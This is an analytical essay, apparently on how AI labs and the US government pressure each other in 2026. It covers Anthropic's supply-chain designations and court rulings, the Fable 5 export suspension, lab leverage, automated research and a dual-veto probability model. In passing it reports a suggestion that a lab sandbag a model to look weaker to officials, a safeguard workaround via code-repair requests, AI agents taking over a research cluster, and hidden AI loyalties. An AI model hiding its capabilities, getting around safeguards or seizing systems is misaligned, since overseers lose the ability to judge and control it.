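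The government can use procurement as a threat only while another company can do the work. The White House seems aware of this. On 5 June, it issued a memorandum on military AI that replaced a Biden-era one it blamed for dependence on single vendors, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). If the leading labs merged, as Aschenbrenner expects, the government would again depend on a single vendor.

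### Two supply-chain designations and two courts

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that allows officials to exclude a supplier from sensitive government systems. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also forbade every contractor, supplier and partner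 of the military to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense.

More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the government's full measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026, many times the value of the agreement it had risked by refusing.

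The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge them separately because Congress requires challenges under the broader statute to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Mondaq, *Two Courts, Two Postures*).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Defense purchases for national security systems | Purchases across the federal government |
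| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled on them fully in August. The department's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not do so. Once the company hands over a model, it cannot see the department's prompts, change the model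 or shut it down, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers then relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

Lin did not believe officials had feared this. Hegseth's department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the same two restrictions were in force. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company the hearing the Fifth Amendment required. She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, and that no law allowed Hegseth to order contractors to boycott the company. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers,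 and stressed that the department could still choose any vendor it liked.

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic, refusing on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during an active conflict. They accepted that Anthropic could not recover its losses from the government even if it won.

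In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. His argument depends on what counts as "manipulate". Anthropic deliberately affects how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks, and the majority read the statute as requiring no bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But he thought the department could reasonably worry that a defense system built on Claude might "fail to engage".

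He relied partly on an incident in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press accounts in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Lin had considered the same incident and found it weak evidence. The government's record did not show what worried the executive, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

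There is a similar difference over Claude's past refusals. The majority pointed to tasks that the model had declined for government users. The one refusal that the government's lawyers kept raising in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority's broader point still holds, since whoever trains the next model decides a good deal about what it will refuse. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court considered this influence sufficient even after the government had abandoned its claim about control of deployed models.

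Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was worried about things like sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not mean to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the ruling a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary’s demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Michael celebrated the decision on X, writing that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

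The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, since "any person" covers more than "an adversary", but their findings about motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that officials would not have acted as they did without Anthropic's public criticism, whereas the D.C. majority found that they acted because the company had refused an essential contract term. These motives are hard to separate because Anthropic's criticism largely consisted of explaining that refusal. Hegseth's announcement, which complained of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling", supports Lin's finding. The majority's finding better explains why the conflict began only when the department demanded new terms, although Amodei had been speaking publicly about AI safety for years.

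For now, Anthropic is still excluded from defense work but is not subject to the wider boycott. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the surviving order as an active requirement. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

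### Export controls and the Fable 5 suspension

Export controls let the government restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. They apply inside the United States too, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as exporting it to that person's country. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

On 12 June 2026, shortly after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The government cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of its concern, which Anthropic understood to be a suspected way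 around the model's safeguards.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic turned both models off for all its customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying at once. The difficulty was probably that AI companies do not ordinarily know their users' nationalities. The government caused the suspension, which lasted about 18 days, but Anthropic chose to apply it to everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells AI developers to consider whether they now need controls that check nationality. A lab with such controls could have kept serving Americans, but it would still have had to deny some of its own researchers access to the model.

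A company has few ways to resist such an order. Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from the ordinary rules for reviewing agency actions, so a lab generally cannot ask a judge to strike one down as arbitrary, one of the grounds on which Anthropic won in California. It could still bring a constitutional claim, and it might also argue that the rules do not cover its service, because the Commerce Department's older guidance generally did not count remote use of software as an export if no copy was delivered. Either challenge would have taken time, and Anthropic announced its compliance the same day.

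Officials can also press a lab indirectly by delaying or refusing export licences for the chips it needs to run its models in a foreign data center. This pressure falls first on the chip company and the data center's owner, so there may be no decision against the lab itself for it to challenge.

### Clearances and classification

A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and its employees need personal ones. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months of vetting. A lab that loses its clearance also loses its classified contracts and, probably more important in a joint project, its place in meetings where officials discuss threats and plans. Judges very rarely question a decision to deny a personal clearance. In a 1988 case about a Navy employee, the Supreme Court ruled that such decisions belong to the executive branch.

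Clearances can also change who works at a lab. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, who generally cannot get clearances. An official who required clearances for a lab's most important research would in effect decide which researchers could continue it. A lab can avoid the problem by keeping its main research unclassified and doing government work in a separate unit, as many technology companies do.

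Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it. They normally cannot classify research that a private lab pays for and keeps to itself, but a contract can change that. A company that enters a joint project may therefore give up its right to publish its work, or to warn the public about it, when it signs the agreement.

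### Approval of releases

The administration has no published power to license AI models. But based on several developments, some observers say the government now approves releases in practice.

On 5 May, before Trump's 2 June order on pre-release testing, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to the newsletter AI Central. The June order created a category of "covered frontier models", which officials define through classified benchmarks, as Mintz explains. The Center for American Progress says the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework for developers of these models in early August but declined to publish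 it.

A lab may thus learn only from officials whether its model is covered and what they expect of it. It can legally decline to take part. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Fable 5 directive showed what officials could do to a model already on sale. A company planning a launch has to consider that its customers might lose the product overnight, which would hurt the company more than a month of testing.

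That makes "approval" a fair description of the incentives, but it is harder to defend as a description of what officials do. Officials would be approving releases only if they were telling companies to wait and the companies were obeying. Outsiders cannot count such cases, because the framework is secret and companies have little reason to publicize a rebuke. The Fable 5 directive came after the launch, which suggests that, at least in June, the government was not reliably settling its objections beforehand. Some bills in Congress would create a formal license, which would at least require officials to give reasons that a court could review.

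Informal approval lets officials change their demands without writing a rule, and it lets companies avoid a statute that might be stricter. It also leaves a lab little to sue over, because if an evaluator suggests a delay and the lab agrees, there is no order for a judge to examine.

### How much a company can refuse

Anthropic refused the US military and stayed in business. The California injunction restored its access to federal customers, and the government's lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen since the ban. On 17 April, less than two months after the President had sworn never to deal with the company again, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a model with unusual cyber capabilities. A lab with large private revenue and a model that officials want can evidently refuse a particular use, if it is willing to give up much of the defense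 market. A lab that depended on government contracts or compute would lose far more by refusing.

How quickly an order takes effect matters as much as whether it is legal. After Anthropic sued over the February measures, it waited 17 days for an injunction, which is quick for a federal court but about as long as the whole Fable 5 suspension lasted. When an order takes effect within hours, a company must decide whether to obey long before a judge can rule on whether it has to.

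The D.C. Circuit's ruling would also affect a joint project. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading they all "manipulate" their products, and the Secretary of War has wide discretion over which of them to designate as a risk. If a partnership agreement gave the company a veto over certain uses, as in the dual veto described earlier, officials could sign it and later treat the company's first refusal as grounds for a designation. If the full court reverses the panel, this threat will weaken, though the department could still contract with a more compliant lab instead. If the ruling stands, a company that wants a veto it can safely use will need Congress to write one into law.

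## What a lab can use to press the government

A lab can bargain with the government when it has something that officials want and cannot easily get elsewhere, as the White House's talks with Amodei about Mythos suggest. That may be the model, the people who know how to build the next one, or private knowledge of what the current model can do. Labs can also spend money on politics, as other industries do.

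### Custody of the weights

A lab with the only copies of its model weights can refuse to hand them over. When Hegseth wanted Claude without restrictions, he could cancel contracts and threaten Anthropic's other business, but his department could not run an unrestricted Claude until somebody trained one. To seize the weights, officials would need legal authority and engineers who could find the files and get them working elsewhere, and the company could go to court in the meantime.

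A lab's power to withhold a model gives it the most leverage before the model is released. That leverage is much weaker once a government department has its own copy, which the lab cannot change or switch off. The lab can still threaten to withhold the next version, but this works slowly because the old copy keeps working as well as before and loses value only as better models appear.

Weights are also easy to copy. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. If so, he says, it has fuller access to frontier models than the US government does. He doesn't cite a particular theft, but even the possibility weakens a lab's position, because a company that can't keep out a foreign intelligence service has a poor argument for being the sole custodian of its weights.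 Wiblin wants Congress to make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models, which would probably bring government security staff closer to the weights.

A lab may not have sole custody of its models, because cloud companies run many of them in their own data centers. These companies also have their own relations with Washington. If a lab refuses an official's request, its cloud provider may be more willing to comply.

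### Capabilities that officials cannot check

A lab's staff usually know more than any official about what an unreleased model can do. They can stress the model's power to win contracts or protection, or play it down to avoid restrictions.

The Fable 5 suspension strengthened the second incentive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that labs now had a reason to hide what their models could do. He quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who wrote that OpenAI should "sandbag" its next release, or make the model look weaker than it was. Mowshowitz couldn't tell whether Patel was joking.

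But the same episode shows that having better information than the government can give a lab little leverage. Officials learned of the supposed weakness from Amazon. According to thezvi, in *AI #173*, it amounted to asking Fable to fix some code. Fable would have refused a direct request to hack a server, but it would find security flaws in order to repair them, and a user could then work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. Amodei explained to officials why he saw no need to withdraw the model, but he did not persuade them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and ally of the administration, complained that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon and was now minimizing a way to use it.

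Anthropic may well have been right about the flaws. But officials who cannot check a company's reassurances may act on someone else's warning, and a company that has advertised the danger of its own models will find it harder to calm them. A lab's private knowledge is therefore more useful for concealing something than for proving it.

Independent testing weakens this leverage. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Fable's safeguards before its release and found a substantial way around them, according to the same newsletter. The Commerce Department's testing center has also evaluated unreleased models, though under voluntary agreements. Days before the suspension, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research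 that could worsen those dangers. The government could then block or reverse a release based on the results.

Under that proposal, a company would give up some of its private knowledge in return for a rule that officials also had to follow. Amodei wanted safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, protections that Anthropic did not get in June. But the blocking power he proposed applies only to releases, so a lab could still know far more than the government about a model it used only internally.

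Congress could ask about such models directly. Wiblin suggests making company staff answer under oath which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training, how much compute they are using, and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. He also wants a full account of an incident in which a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. A well-informed outsider still has to ask these basic questions in late 2026, which suggests that the companies have a large information advantage.

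### Agencies that depend on the models

An agency that has built its work around a model needs time to replace it. Trump gave Hegseth's department and other agencies six months to phase out Claude, which is a rough official estimate of how long a replacement would take.

Federal use of generative AI has grown quickly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted 32 uses at 11 selected agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. The military's platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had more than a million users by February 2026. Neither figure is a good measure of dependence, because many of those users may be able to do without the chatbot easily, while a small intelligence unit might be unable to work without one particular model. The Cairo Review mentions reported use of Anthropic's Mythos by the National Security Agency (NSA), which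 intercepts foreign communications. If those reports are right, a few users at the NSA could give Anthropic more leverage than a much larger number of clerks would.

The labs have given up revenue to become hard to replace. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to federal agencies for $1 for a year. At that price, the only worthwhile gains for the labs were that agencies would get used to the assistants and might sign a full-price contract later.

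Officials can reduce their dependence on any one lab by using several vendors, which works as long as the vendors' models are about equally good. The strength of a lab's threat to withdraw therefore depends roughly on how much better its model is than the next best one. Making the threat may also be dangerous for the lab. Hegseth's department treated Anthropic's refusal of two uses as a reason to remove it altogether, and a lab that openly exploited an agency's dependence would give officials a much better reason to do the same.

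### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million, much of it on subjects other than AI.

The campaign sums are larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised $125 million in 2025 from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who want light national rules in place of separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Both figures predate most of the midterm campaign. Brockman and Anthropic backed opposing sides, so some of the money presumably cancelled out.

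The election did not go well for opponents of regulation. By Wiblin's count, Democrats won at least 250 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for voters' anger. He reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. It is hard for a company to overcome such lopsided opinion by spending money, although money can still influence the details of a bill that few voters will read.

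A company that wants to stop a law may not need Congress. Trump opposes binding regulation of AI, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. In 2025, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. Whatever their motive, the goodwill of one person who can veto a bill is more useful to a lab than the gratitude of several dozen representatives. It is also less secure, because Trump can change his mind after a single alarming briefing and no donor can hold him to a promise.

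Wiblin points out that the veto is weaker against bills that fund the government or the military, since vetoing one would mean a shutdown or no defense budget. Members of Congress who want AI rules can attach them to these bills. A lab that wants Congress to protect its right to refuse certain uses could try to get that protection added in the same way.

### What the staff know, and what they can do together

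Weights and compute are enough to run a model, but building a better one also takes experienced researchers. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard argues that there is no fixed recipe for a frontier model. Much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that researchers learned it through practice and never fully wrote it down, so a government that seized the lab's documents would not get all of it. For example, a researcher may recognize from a few odd measurements that a training run is going wrong, or remember why the team abandoned a promising method two years ago.

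The government could not easily force a lab's staff to stay. The Defense Production Act's priority power expressly excludes contracts of employment, so an order under it would bind the company and not the individual researcher. The Thirteenth Amendment also forbids involuntary servitude. Without something like a military draft, the government would have to persuade researchers to stay.

The clearest example of what employees can do by threatening to leave comes from a dispute within OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he was back within five days. Aschenbrenner probably had this episode in mind when he dismissed the labs' special boards. The employees were nearly unanimous, could move together to another employer, and had a financial reason to rescue the company,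 because a planned sale of their shares depended on it. A protest against a government project would probably have none of these advantages, and a project that had absorbed the leading labs would leave employees with no comparable employer in the country.

Refusing one kind of work is easier than leaving, but it usually achieves less. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let its contract lapse, and other companies took over the work. In early 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter urging their employers to resist military pressure for looser limits. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused.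 OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's ban on Anthropic, although it said its contract respected similar limits.

Employees of many more companies joined the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller labs. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own lab. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace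 the frontier of automated AI development".

The employees who signed the open letter were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, as thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives, including Amodei, signed too. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

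The letter shows that large numbers of employees at rival labs can agree on a text and sign it. It is much weaker evidence that they would strike or resign together. Employees whose companies had endorsed the letter could sign without defying them, and the signers did not threaten to act if Washington ignored them. The letter therefore doesn't show how many employees would defy their managers, or their managers and the government at once.

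The letter made it somewhat easier for executives to discuss slowing down in public. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the next day Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. But the letter gave nobody new power to slow development. None of the four layers of the White House Accord, signed two months later, sets a pace for development, and Wiblin still describes Trump as firmly against pacing after the midterms.

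One person's resignation may have done more to build support in Congress for action on AI. Wiblin thinks two things did the most: a series of attacks by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the departure of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. This is one observer's judgment and would be hard to prove. If he is right, though, Coxon's influence came from the attention people pay to an insider who gives up a very good job to warn them, and did not depend on Anthropic being unable to replace him.

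Secrecy would weaken that kind of influence considerably, because a researcher who publicly explained why she left could be prosecuted if her reasons were classified.

Many of the researchers are foreigners, which weakens their position further. After the Fable 5 directive, Yo Shavit of OpenAI warned that colleagues on visas should plan for losing access to internal models within a couple of months, which would leave them unable to do their jobs. A worker on the most common skilled visa generally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another employer willing to sponsor them, which discourages resigning in protest. But excluding these researchers would also harm the country. Dave Kasten, whom thezvi also quotes, compared it to the 1955 deportation of Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who went on to build up China's missile programme.

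### Whether automated research would remove that leverage

Most of these limits on the government depend on its needing a lab's people. The economist Tyler Cowen described several of them in June 2026, soon after the Fable 5 suspension began. In Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, he lists constraints on what the government can do:

- It needs the main AI companies to stay in business and wants their stock-market launches to go reasonably well. Restrictions on foreigners also make it harder for the companies to recruit and to sell abroad.
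- It wants to use access to models as an instrument of power, so it must let some foreigners have access.
- It has to stay ahead of China.
- Its restrictions must be enforceable, and a rule of "U.S. citizens only" is not, because people can fake citizenship or hire an American to do the work.
- It cannot nationalize the companies "and then proceed to run them effectively".
- Chinese and other open models keep improving, even if they are well behind.

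Cowen guessed that the government would harden some of its own systems and then allow the model back, perhaps with extra safeguards. The suspension did end after about 18 days. He also expected similar confrontations to recur, each leaving both the companies and the government weaker.

He does not argue for the point about nationalization, but jhallard's account of tacit knowledge suggests why it might be true. If the people who know how to build the next model leave after a takeover, the government will have acquired an expensive model that will soon be out of date.

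Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, replied that automated research would let the state run a lab without its staff. A model that could plan experiments, write the code and interpret the results would hold much of the knowledge a lab now loses when a researcher leaves. The state would need the weights and the computers, and it can physically seize both.

Andreas Kirsch, a machine-learning researcher, warned that this would also remove internal dissent, which is a separate issue from Curran's point about whether the state could make a seized lab work. Human researchers can argue, refuse, resign or call a journalist. An AI workforce might refuse some orders if its developers had trained it to, but whoever holds the weights can try to train the refusals away. The AIs might also have secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group.

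Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude carried out the work under human supervision, and the company said that none of it was fully autonomous.

On those numbers, Curran's reply was wrong as a description of August 2026. Claude led about a quarter of the work, and people supervised it. A government that took over Anthropic that month and lost its researchers would have lost the people who supervised that quarter and worked on the rest. The figures also come from the company, which used its own models to make the ratings, and we can't tell from a share of the total whether the work Claude didn't lead was routine or included the decisions on which everything else depends.

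The change over six months is more favorable to Curran, but two measurements are not enough to predict a date. If Claude's share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100 percent in early 2028. If it kept multiplying at the same rate, it would get there before the end of November 2026, which is hardly credible. Progress could also stall on the hardest tasks. Wiblin says that growing evidence suggests full automation of AI research could be possible as soon as 2027.

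The staff's leverage could shrink well before research is fully automated. Suppose a lab needs 1,000 researchers today and later needs only 50 to supervise its models. Each of the 50 would be harder to replace, and a walkout by all of them would still stop the work. But officials would have to win over only 50 people, whom they could pay extremely well and watch closely. They might also find 50 substitutes at other labs, which they could not do for 1,000. Kirsch's worry would then already apply, because a small, carefully chosen group is less likely to include somebody who objects.

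A lab's executives have good commercial reasons to automate research, since it saves money and may put them ahead of competitors. Automation would also make the weights and computers more valuable and employees less necessary. That would strengthen the executives' position against their staff. It might weaken their position against the government, which can seize a data center but not a researcher's willingness to work.

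## How the two leaderships come to share an interest

The government and the labs have put heavy pressure on each other, and this gives the public some protection. If each can block the other, anyone who wants to misuse an AGI project has to get past both. But that protection lasts only while the two leaderships want different things, and by the end of 2026 they had a good deal in common. Former technology executives and investors held federal posts, OpenAI had offered the government shares, the Commerce Department was helping AI companies find customers abroad, and the President had lobbied Nvidia's board to rehire its chief executive.

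### How much protection two vetoes give

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the dual veto as an advantage of leaving AGI to companies that governments regulate and anyone can invest in. He argues that such a company needs the approval of both its own leaders and the government, whereas an AGI Manhattan Project would need only the government's. He claims only that the potential for more checks may exist. He also notes that officials sometimes misuse their powers, as executives do, and that the comparison may depend on how far one trusts the particular people likely to be in charge.

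Counting two consents against one slightly oversimplifies the comparison. A government project would probably still need money from Congress, which is a kind of second consent. A lab can also do many things that officials cannot legally stop or do not know about, especially with a model it uses only internally. Where both consents are necessary, a simple calculation shows how much the second one adds and what can undermine it.

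Suppose somebody inside the project wants to use its best model to read the private messages of a senator who is investigating it. Say, purely for illustration, that the company's leaders would consent to 20 percent of orders this abusive, and so would the officials. If the two decisions are statistically independent, the order passes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percent of the time. If the officials instead consent in 80 percent of the cases where the company's leaders do, it passes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 16 percent of the time.

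| Whose consent the order needs | Chance that one order passes | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| One side only | 20% | 89% |
| Both sides, deciding independently | 4% | 34% |
| Both sides, where the second agrees in 80% of the cases in which the first does | 16% | 83% |

The last column treats the ten orders as unrelated, but real orders would be related. Two leaderships that have approved one abuse together may approve the next more readily, because each can now expose the other.

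The officials in the bottom row need not be any worse people. They may still consent to 20 of every 100 abusive orders, with 16 of those among the 20 that the executives approve and only 4 among the 80 that the executives refuse. Studying the officials alone would reveal no change, because the only difference is that the two sides now mostly approve the same abusive orders.

The two leaderships could reach the same decisions for several reasons. Both might profit from a higher share price or fear the same foreign rival. A company might accept an order it dislikes in return for an export licence. One side might go along with the other out of fear, as a lab could after seeing how Anthropic suffered for refusing. They might also consult the same AI system and get the same bad advice.

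Nobody has published a record of abusive orders and who consented to them, so the evidence is about ties between the two leaderships. Much of it shows only that people met or used to work together. Showing influence also requires a decision that moved in the direction one side wanted and some reason to think that side caused the move, and even then the decision may have been a good one.

### Officials from the industry

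David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's "AI and crypto czar" when the administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan contained more than 90 federal actions, including help for companies building data centers. Trump promoted it at a Washington event co-hosted by the All-In Podcast, which Sacks presents with three other technology investors, according to CBS News' *White House unveils U.S. strategic plan on AI. Here's what it includes*. The other host was the Hill and Valley Forum. Jacob Helberg, one of its founders, had been a member of the U.S.-China Commission, which recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI.

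Eadicicco and Duffy (2025) report in *Trump reveals plan to win in AI* that officials said they had based the plan on recommendations from the private sector, academics and civil society groups. The plan included export packages meant to make American technology the global standard, which Silicon Valley leaders had asked for. So the companies could give the administration their views and got something they wanted. That is more than contact, but it is weak evidence that they changed anyone's mind, because the administration had begun removing Biden's AI rules months earlier and might have written much the same plan without the companies' advice.

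Two of the four leaders Trump named for the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, also came from the industry, according to Mint. One of them, Scott Kupor, helped build the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz from its start in 2009 and became a managing partner. The firm manages more than $45 billion and is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, the super PAC that wants light national rules for AI. Kupor will help recommend what the federal government's role should be. Until the Force reports, nobody can compare its recommendations with what his old firm wants, so his appointment shows only an opportunity for influence.

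Emil Michael, Uber's chief business officer from 2013 to 2017, wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, so officials who come from the tech industry don't always side with AI companies. His record doesn't rule out a preference for particular firms, since an official can be hard on one lab and easy on its rivals.

Some executives serve the government without leaving their companies. In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technologists as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit that advises it on technology. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer. A year later, Hegseth appointed the investor Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Kupor's old firm, to a Pentagon board, according to Il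 Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). These arrangements give the companies regular contact with the military and give some individuals duties to both sides. The arrangements alone do not show that they changed what the Army bought.

Defenders of such appointments usually argue that the government needs people who understand the technology, and this is a strong argument. A veto does little good if the official who holds it has to take a company's word for the danger, as officials took Amazon's word about Fable 5. An official who has trained models, or run a company that sells them, is harder to fool, and in the United States nearly everyone with that experience got it in the industry.

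But the government can get the expertise without the conflict of interest. An investor who sells his shares when he joins the government keeps his expertise. The conflict comes from what an official still stands to gain, such as profits from investments he has kept or a well-paid job afterwards. On this view, the reserve officers deserve closer attention than Michael does, because an executive who returns to a lab between periods of duty still has an interest in its success, whereas Michael left Uber in 2017.

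### Shares in the companies

The chipmaker Intel is the precedent for a government stake in a large technology company. In August 2025, Trump publicly called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to lose his job, describing him as "highly conflicted" because he had invested in Chinese companies with military ties. According to Semafor's *At Intel and beyond, CEOs find success going direct*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Michael Dell were among those who contacted Trump or his aides to vouch for Tan. Tan met Trump on 11 August, and Trump then praised his "amazing story". The government soon announced that it was taking 10 percent of Intel, and private investors, including Nvidia, followed.

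Semafor's sources thought the calls had helped, and the President did reverse himself, so this is fair evidence that executives influenced a government decision. It is less clear who gained power over Intel, because the company said that the government would have no board seat and would vote its shares with the directors on most matters.

OpenAI offered something similar for itself. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, cites a CNBC report that by June 2026 White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares, and a public fund would pass the returns to Americans. Trump described it as a concept in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". When reporters asked about Senator Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the big AI companies, Trump said he and Sanders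 were not that far apart on economics.

In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's executives had suggested in early-stage talks that the government receive a 5 percent stake, and that the government might seek the same from other developers. Deutscher (2026) summarizes the report in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent would be worth $42.6 billion. The same stake in Anthropic would be worth $48.25 billion. The plan might need an act of Congress. The talks are well documented, and Trump's warm words suggest that the offer pleased him, but the talks had produced only an offer, not a completed deal.

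Supporters say that stakes would share the gains from AI with people who might otherwise lose their jobs to it and get nothing. The benefit is real but small at 5 percent. The OpenAI stake is worth a little over $300 for each of the country's roughly 130 million households, and the yearly dividend would be much less.

How much a public stake in a lab would weaken the government's willingness to restrain it depends on the stake's size and terms. Suppose that halting a dangerous model would cut OpenAI's value by a tenth. With a 5 percent stake, the public fund would lose about $4.3 billion, which is hardly enough to sway a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. With Sanders's 50 percent stake, it would lose about $43 billion. The political damage might matter sooner than the financial loss, because a President who has sent every household a dividend in his own name would be reluctant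 to explain why the next one is smaller.

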